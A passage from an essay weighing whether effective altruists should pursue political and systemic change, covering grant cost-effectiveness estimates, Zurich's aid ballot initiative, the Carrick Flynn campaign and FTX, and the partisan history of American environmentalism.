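| Expected gain | $180 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Gain per dollar | $5,000 | $100 |

One of the best-tested anti-poverty programmes, which gives very poor families assets and training, returns about $1.60 per dollar. Even the pessimistic estimate for the think tank is much higher. But if the estimate assumes a typical growth spurt instead of India's, and the comparison is with one of GiveWell's best malaria charities, the think tank and the charity come out roughly equal.

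India is also a case that went well, and the table has no row for harm. By Pritchett's own figures, the 20 largest growth spurts added about $30 trillion to the world's output, while the 20 largest slowdowns cost about $35 trillion. Economists contributed to some of the slowdowns too. If a think tank adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a $3.6 trillion gain and 0.9 points to the chance of an equal loss, the expected loss cancels nine-tenths of the expected gain. If it adds 1.1 points to the chance of the loss, it does more harm than good on average. A trial in a few hundred villages avoids this danger, because a bad idea fails there before anyone tries it on a whole country.

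Defenders of growth work reply that sceptics can't claim both that economists have no influence on growth and that their influence is too dangerous. They add that economic collapses seem easier to predict than booms. For example, economists warned Venezuela's leaders what their policies would do, but the leaders ignored them and the economy collapsed. If collapses are easier to predict, altruists may be better at recognising a ruinous policy than at choosing the best one, and a donor worried about *H* could concentrate on preventing disasters.

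### What a funder's estimates show

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has compared politics with charity in its own grantmaking. It scores a grant by how many dollars would have to go to average Americans to do as much good as one dollar of the grant. The average American had about $34,000 a year, and people who received cash from the charity GiveDirectly had about $290. If doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, a dollar is worth roughly 100 times as much to the poorer person, so cash transfers score "100x". GiveWell's best charities did 5 to 15 times as much good per dollar as cash, so they score about 1,000x.

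In 2019 Open Philanthropy reviewed 33 of its larger grants for US policy and scientific research, worth $73 million in total. *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* reports that staff had expected all 33 to reach 100x, but only eight to reach 1,000x. Those eight totaled about $32 million, and more than half of that went to Target Malaria, which does scientific research rather than US policy advocacy.

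These advance estimates were probably too optimistic, because the staff who made them already wanted to recommend the grants and often left out obvious discounts, such as the chance that the research behind a policy wouldn't replicate. But the average across all 33, weighted by money, was slightly above 1,000x, and a funder that expects most grants to fail and a few to succeed enormously should care more about that average than about the eight. Even people who favoured policy work rarely expected a particular grant to be better than GiveWell's charities, but this doesn't show that policy work is worse.

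Newer figures are better evidence of how well anyone can judge. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that its researchers and GiveWell's assessed samples of each other's grants. On GiveWell's grants, mostly for health programmes, Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. On its own grants, many of them for policy and research, they were about three times as high, up from 1.27 times in 2022. The samples and the researchers had changed, so the rise may not mean much. But a threefold gap between two teams with similar values and methods still shows a lot of uncertainty. The teams were disagreeing about how much good the grants do, though, whereas Bob feared that they might do harm.

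Coefficient Giving has since expanded its funding for both policy work and GiveWell's recommendations. Its *Global Growth* fund will spend at least $40 million over three years, mainly on policy research and advice in poorer countries. In July 2026 it also raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion and halved its minimum standard for global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000x to 1,000x. The unit is now a dollar to someone earning $50,000, so this isn't quite the 1,000x of 2019. Its reasons included GiveWell's "stronger feedback loops". Alexander Berger also saw modest extra value in having GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants alongside the funder's riskier policy and research grants. Otis Reid thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounted for such factors.

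### A vote in Zurich

Some political work has a result that anyone can look up. In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, then based in Switzerland, began collecting signatures for a ballot initiative to raise the city of Zurich's foreign aid budget from $3 million a year to $87 million. City councillors and large charities disliked the initiative, and its organisers put its chances below 1 percent. The organisers offered to withdraw it if the council put a more modest version to the voters. The council agreed by 79 votes to 38, with the right-wing parties against, and in November 2019 the new version won 69.7 percent of the vote.

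Zurich's development aid budget was due to rise to about $8 million a year, and the city has to consider research on effectiveness when it spends the money. *EAF’s ballot initiative doubled Zurich’s development aid* estimates that the campaign cost $220,000, mostly in senior staff time, and raised between $20 million and $160 million in aid, in present value. The organisers discounted this aid heavily because it probably does less good per dollar than GiveWell's top charities. After the discount, each dollar they spent was worth between $1.40 and $50 given to those charities.

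The calculation leaves out what the aid costs Zurich's residents, but this hardly changes the result. The organisers assumed that cash transfers do 1 to 10 times as much good as the city's aid. If cash transfers do 100 times as much good as leaving the money with people in a rich country, the city's aid does 10 to 100 times as much, and subtracting the residents' loss removes only 1 to 10 percent of the benefit. A bigger problem is that the vote set the size of the budget but not how the city would spend it. The organisers expected much of the money to go to large local charities.

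Even so, Zurich is a good example of what Alice recommended. The change was limited, the voters could see what they were getting, and a later council could cut the budget again. The organisers also corrected their plan after a bad reception and admitted that they had overestimated the original proposal's chances. But these features would not have helped Engels much in judging whether the political changes he supported would do good.

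### Do the methods hide the best options?

Philosophers have asked whether estimates like these are the right test. Brian Berkey defended effective altruism against the complaint that it neglects institutions. According to Broi's summary in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Berkey argued that every version of the complaint he examined either takes an implausible position or doesn't contradict the movement's principles. As Wiblin had said, those principles don't rule out changing institutions.

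Some socialists reply that the movement accepts too narrow a range of evidence. Trials and cost estimates measure what happens within the existing economy. Judging whether capitalism keeps people poor takes history and a theory of how whole societies work, and neither will produce a number that everyone accepts. Defenders of charity also rely on such judgements when they credit markets with the huge fall in poverty since 1950. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that buying bed nets avoids politics, but a much weaker reason to fund a revolution. If nobody can test whether socialism would have done better, nobody can estimate *p* reliably, and the twentieth century gives good reason to fear a very large *H*.

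Antonin Broi accepts the movement's principles but looks for a fault in its methods. Effective altruists usually assume diminishing returns, so they fund the cheapest opportunities first. But some changes might do nothing until enough people support them. Broi imagines two donors who can each fund an ordinary charity or a systemic change. The charity produces 0.6 units of good if one donor funds it and 1 unit if both do. The systemic change produces 2 units, but only if both fund it. If each donor chooses the option that would do the most good with their donation alone, both will fund the charity and produce 1 unit.

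He doesn't claim that any real cause works this way, and he admits that uncontroversial examples are hard to find. A law either passes or it doesn't, but since nobody knows how much campaigning it will take, each extra dollar may still add a little less to its chances than the one before. Shulman suggested that donors who do face a threshold could pool their money in a lottery, so that one of them wins enough to pay for the whole project, though the winner would still have to decide whether the project was a good idea.

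## Does taking political sides damage a movement?

In Part II of *Beware Systemic Change*, Alexander worries that altruists who take sides in politics may harm their movement even if they pick the right side and win. This still seemed right to him after he lost confidence in Part I. Two people who want to heal the sick and feed the hungry can buy bed nets together for years without discussing immigration. If their movement starts campaigning for open borders, and one of them prefers Bernie Sanders's more restrictive approach, they will probably fight about it.

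Alexander had mixed views on open borders, and the jokes about stupid opponents put him off. He says only seven percent of Americans fully support the policy. Many of the rest might look up effective altruism, find its members ridiculing people like them, and conclude that the recruiting pitch is "We think you're wrong and stupid, come join our movement."

The seven percent figure probably exaggerates the loss, since plenty of people who don't fully support a policy can work beside people who do. Mockery was also much of what repelled Alexander, and a movement could drop it without changing its position. But he was worried about more than one issue. If a movement takes ten positions, each acceptable to 80 percent of possible recruits, and opinions on them are unrelated, only 33 percent will accept the first five and 11 percent will accept all ten. In practice, people who reject one left-wing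 position tend to reject others too, so the numbers fall more slowly, but the recruits who remain are more alike.

Most effective altruists already share similar politics. In a 2024 survey of 2,078 of them, 70 percent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 percent on the right. YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* survey, from the end of the same year, put only 26 percent of American adults left of centre, though the comparison is rough because many effective altruists live elsewhere. This imbalance supports Alice's argument that their donations wouldn't cancel out, but it also means that if the movement took sides, it would nearly always take the same one.

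Partisan campaigning can't explain most of the imbalance, because respondents also leaned left in earlier surveys, when the movement did hardly any campaigning. It is less clear whether conservatives are more likely to leave. When the surveyors tried to match 2022 respondents to the 2024 responses, they found no match for about 75 percent of those on the left, centre-left and centre, and 85 percent of those on the right and centre-right. Alexander would expect a gap in that direction, but the right-leaning group had only 79 people, and people can skip a survey without leaving the movement.

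### The row about lunch

As evidence that effective altruism was too fragile for politics, Alexander cited a dispute over the movement's 2015 conference, which had served some meat. He was two thousand miles away but heard about it on Facebook, Tumblr and his own blog. Several people threatened to quit effective altruism.

His first version said only that the organisers had served a non-vegetarian lunch option at an event with many vegetarians. Buck, the commenter who had argued for a "market inefficiency in morality", objected that this left out the reason for the anger. The organisers had told people that all the food would be vegan, and some had paid $400 for tickets on that understanding. Two days before the event, attendees learned that there would be lots of chicken and eggs.

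Alexander changed the post to say that the conference had advertised vegetarian meals, which wasn't quite right either. Another commenter explained that the promise had spread by word of mouth, and quoted Oliver Habryka, who had helped choose the food and blamed a misunderstanding among three people before anyone had made an official decision. Buck knew of at least one written confirmation from an organiser but agreed that nobody had advertised the meals publicly, and called the mistake "about as forgivable as mistakes get".

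The corrected story supports Alexander's argument less, because a broken promise would annoy the members of any club. But Buck also said that animal advocates already suspected the rest of the movement of not respecting them. Habryka had struggled with the problem Alexander describes. About a tenth of attendees said they couldn't go without meat. They would eat by themselves if he banned it, but the vegans might feel insulted if he served it. He kept the meat apart from the other food, with a sign asking people to take it only if they couldn't eat anything else. He later thought he had underestimated the insult.

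Any damage didn't last. In the 2024 survey, vegans, vegetarians, people trying to eat less meat and unrestricted meat-eaters each made up 20 to 26 percent of respondents.

### Becoming another think tank

Alexander also feared that politics would be too attractive. People find endless reasons to spend money on their own tribe, and he valued effective altruism for answering them with "NO! BED NETS!" He expected a civil war if everyone became very interested in systemic change, but thought that if everyone gave 10 percent of their income to effective charity, the money would be more than enough to end world poverty.

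Alexander thought a more political movement would gradually become something like the Brookings Institution, a leading Washington think tank. Brookings had a budget of $100 million a year, which he calculated was well above what the entire world spent on deworming. The libertarian Cato Institute had $30 million, which he guessed was more than all AI risk and effective animal rights charities had combined. He admired people who worked to improve policy, but there were already many of them, and he didn't want to lose a rarer kind of movement.

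Those comparisons are now out of date. GiveWell's $427 million for 2025 is more than four times the Brookings budget he cited. Policy work has not displaced bed nets either, since Coefficient Giving has increased its funding for both. But a foundation can set a separate budget for each, while a loose community of volunteers has a harder time keeping an exciting election from dominating its discussions.

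### What silence costs

In 2025 a writer on the EA Forum argued that effective altruists underestimate the downsides of avoiding partisan politics. The writer accepted that taking sides can antagonise opponents, reduce people's influence and funding, and polarise both the movement and its causes. US law also forbids tax-exempt charities to take part in election campaigns.

But the writer argued that silence misleads people about what matters. Effective altruists tend to defer to senior figures, so when none of them discusses politics in public, others assume it isn't important. Newcomers assume the same, or decide that the movement is missing something obvious. Organisations that do analyse politics keep the results to themselves, so nobody else can build on them. The writer's best example was DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, whose cuts to aid were probably the biggest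 event in global health this decade and surprised most of the community. With a better forecast, charities could have planned for the loss, even if they might not have saved any of the aid.

Despite all this, the writer wanted most of the community to stay largely nonpartisan, while a few people analysed politicians by name, speaking only for themselves, and a few funders paid for research that can't avoid politics. In the writer's view, advocates should aim to be bipartisan, with committed Republicans and Democrats each working inside their own party for the same cause. Only 4.5 percent of effective altruists are on the right, so the movement has few people who could work inside the Republican Party, and the writer admitted to having no solution.

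This is compatible with much of Part II. Alexander feared that the movement would endorse positions, and a person can study what a government will do to foreign aid without asking anyone to vote against that government. This becomes difficult when the analysis clearly favours one party and its readers want to act on it. Neutrality also drives people away. One participant in the discussion found this side of effective altruism "massively alienating".

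A 2026 argument about authoritarianism tested the same line. The owner of a Toronto landscaping firm had joined local anti-fascist protests after seeing a police officer hit an elderly woman. After attending the effective altruism conference in San Francisco, the owner asked on the Forum why hardly anyone there discussed authoritarianism. The owner compared it to cloud on a mountain, which a climber enters gradually, and argued that people who wait until it is obvious will act too late. The owner asked readers to decide in advance what observable event would make them treat it as a priority.

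The organiser of an unofficial side event on democracy replied that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the conferences, had not allowed talks on the topic. The Centre cited the law on tax-exempt charities. Since that law permits discussion of policy, the organiser suspected that the Centre was afraid of the administration, though someone who worked there thought it had just been scrambling. If the organiser is right, this is a good example of the distortion that the 2025 writer described, because people at the conference couldn't tell whether the Centre was afraid or thought democracy didn't matter.

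Others had different reasons for keeping the subject off the agenda. One commenter accepted that the risk was real but complained that most anti-fascist work covers only one side of politics. Alene, who worries mainly about animals, pointed out that half of American society already seemed to be trying to save democracy, while very few people help animals and a large share of those are effective altruists. A reader called Kes answered that the movement can improve how other people spend their money without spending much of its own. Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, has directed $56 million, and Kes thought most of it came from outside the movement. That is a good answer about donations, but it doesn't help much if the movement is short of attention.

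### Would they have opposed slavery?

Elmore (2025) made a harsher charge, that such caution would have kept effective altruists out of the campaign against slavery. *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists* imagines an exchange on the Forum in 1858, in which an effective altruist whose uncle owns slaves complains that abolitionists are extreme and rude, and asks how anyone could keep a plantation job while belonging to their movement. Elmore was criticizing people who want to make AI safer by working with the companies that build it. Forum readers voted the post down to a score of minus 23.

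One reader objected that slavery was a visible atrocity, whereas reasonable people disagree about how dangerous AI will be. Elmore was not convinced that visible harm would have been enough, given how many effective altruists still eat meat and give nothing to animal charities. Another reader thought she had set the bar too high, because an abolitionist was anyone who wanted slavery outlawed, and few abolitionists gave up everything slaves had produced. By that standard, the reader argued, most effective altruists already oppose factory farming and would have opposed slavery.

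In a third reply, a reader described an early American anti-slavery society in which more than half the members owned slaves. A committee proposed that these members free their slaves in stages, but the plan failed and the committee dissolved. The reader thought Elmore's compromised altruist sounded like a real abolitionist. Someone answered that the plan was more like AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, and that nobody should leave either problem to the guilty parties. Another commenter feared that effective altruists would have tolerated a radical such as the Quaker Benjamin Lay but thought his cause hopeless, and worked to improve conditions for slaves instead.

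Nobody can settle what they would have done, but abolition does test Alexander's argument. It was fiercely contested and it split organisations: American Methodists and Baptists both divided over slavery in the 1840s. Alexander was right that taking sides can damage a movement, but abolition was worth the damage. That fits his later description of Part II as a drawback that other factors could outweigh. The example is less useful to someone choosing a side today, because we know in hindsight that the abolitionists were right. Without hindsight, confidence is a poor guide, since Engels was just as sure of himself.

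### Carrick Flynn and FTX

Effective altruists made their first big attempt at electoral politics in 2022. Carrick Flynn, a researcher who had worked on AI policy, ran for Congress in Oregon and made preventing pandemics his top priority. That cause was uncontested in Alexander's sense, but Flynn was one of nine Democrats seeking the nomination.

Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a profile of the committee he funded, reports that he gave $23 million of the $28 million it had raised by the end of June. The committee spent $10.5 million supporting Flynn and nearly $940,000 attacking Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who beat him by about two to one. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022), no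 single committee had ever spent so much on a candidate in a House primary. Protect Our Future also secretly funded a group for Asian Americans in politics. Up to then, the group's only independent spending was $846,000 to support Flynn, who is white.

Daniel_Eth (2022) argued in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, posted the day after the vote, that Carrick Flynn's campaign had hardly hurt the movement's reputation. Opponents attacked the crypto money, his inexperience and his record of voting in only two of the previous thirty elections. They ignored his links to effective altruism, even though he was a vegan who had published on superintelligent AI. The national articles that discussed the movement were mostly positive.

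Daniel_Eth was more worried about how effective altruists had reasoned. A betting market gave Flynn and Salinas each about a 50 percent chance of winning, and some supporters concluded that the race would be close, so a small donation might decide it. But the odds could equally mean that nobody knew who would win, and the margin might still be wide. He was still rather hopeful in his post-mortem, where he guessed that more than 30 percent of American effective altruists would have a decent shot at Congress if they prepared properly.

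During the campaign, a commenter under *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention* warned that such appeals were damaging discussion on the Forum. Habryka said that community leaders would punish anyone who criticised Flynn. Another Forum member doubted this and thought it more likely that potential critics had found the case for Flynn convincing or hadn't got round to writing.

The attack ads did more obvious damage. In the comments on *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a reader traced the sources for an ad that called Salinas a drug company lobbyist. The best support the reader found was that one of her eleven lobbying clients in 2014 was a prescription management company that later gave her campaign $250. Several effective altruists were dismayed that money from their own side had paid for the ad. A local Democratic organiser objected instead to the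 roughly 450 contributions that Flynn's own campaign received from outside Oregon, many from Forum readers. She thought the money would have done much more for pandemic prevention if the donors had spent it on reaching out to Salinas.

FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Willamette Week's *Bankrupt Crypto Firm FTX Wants Political Contributions Back* (2023) reported that the bankrupt company had asked politicians to return his donations and warned them that giving the money to charity would not protect them. When Alexander called for political donations in 2025, he wrote that the collapse had destroyed the movement's early political network and "poisoned the well for future efforts".

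Not all of that damage came from taking sides. Bankman-Fried's fraud would have disgraced the movement even if he had spent every dollar on bed nets. The election is better evidence of a narrower danger, that a campaign leads people who pride themselves on honesty to excuse ads they would normally condemn. The election didn't put everyone off politics. In Jeff Kaufman's *Coming around to political donations* (2026), one of Flynn's donors describes learning to prefer candidates who have already won a local election. Kaufman now plans to make political donations his main form of giving.

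### What happened to environmentalism

American environmentalism has a much longer record. Heninger (2024), in *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, cites polls from 1990 in which more than 70 percent of both Republicans and Democrats wanted more government spending on the environment. Over the next twenty years, Republican support fell dramatically while Democratic support stayed about the same. Gallup's questions on global warming show roughly flat support from 2001 to 2021, so becoming partisan had not made the cause more popular.

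It had not helped in Congress either. Heninger counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945 and found they were most frequent from the 1960s to the 1980s, before the parties divided. In the 1970s and 1980s the Senate ratified four environmental treaties unanimously. It then refused to ratify four that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Presidents could still act alone, but their successors could reverse their decisions. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again.

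Congress may have passed fewer environmental laws after 1990 partly because it had already passed the basic ones. Partisan majorities can also pass major laws. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law, passed without any Republican votes. But three years later a Republican Congress ended many of its clean-energy tax credits early, which is the instability Heninger describes.

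For other movements, the cause of environmentalism's partisan split matters most. In *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, Heninger blames choices made by environmentalists and climate scientists, who allied with Democrats and neglected Republicans who were still receptive, and by fossil fuel companies, which took advantage. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* supports this explanation by noting that the issue divides Americans more than it divides people in other countries. *A review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* accepts that the split happened but finds almost no evidence that environmentalists ignored willing Republicans. Its rival explanation is that the 1990s brought the first policies that seriously threatened fossil fuel profits, and the companies were powerful enough to find political defenders whatever environmentalists did.

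On Heninger's account, a movement can protect itself by making allies in both parties early. If the reviewer's alternative is correct, those allies won't be enough once the movement asks for something that a rich industry wants to stop. It isn't yet clear whether AI regulation will become a partisan issue, since the super PACs that fought over it in 2026 backed candidates from both parties. Handing out bed nets is much less politically risky, because a charity can do it without the support of a Senate majority, though the aid cuts of 2025 showed that global health depends on governments too.
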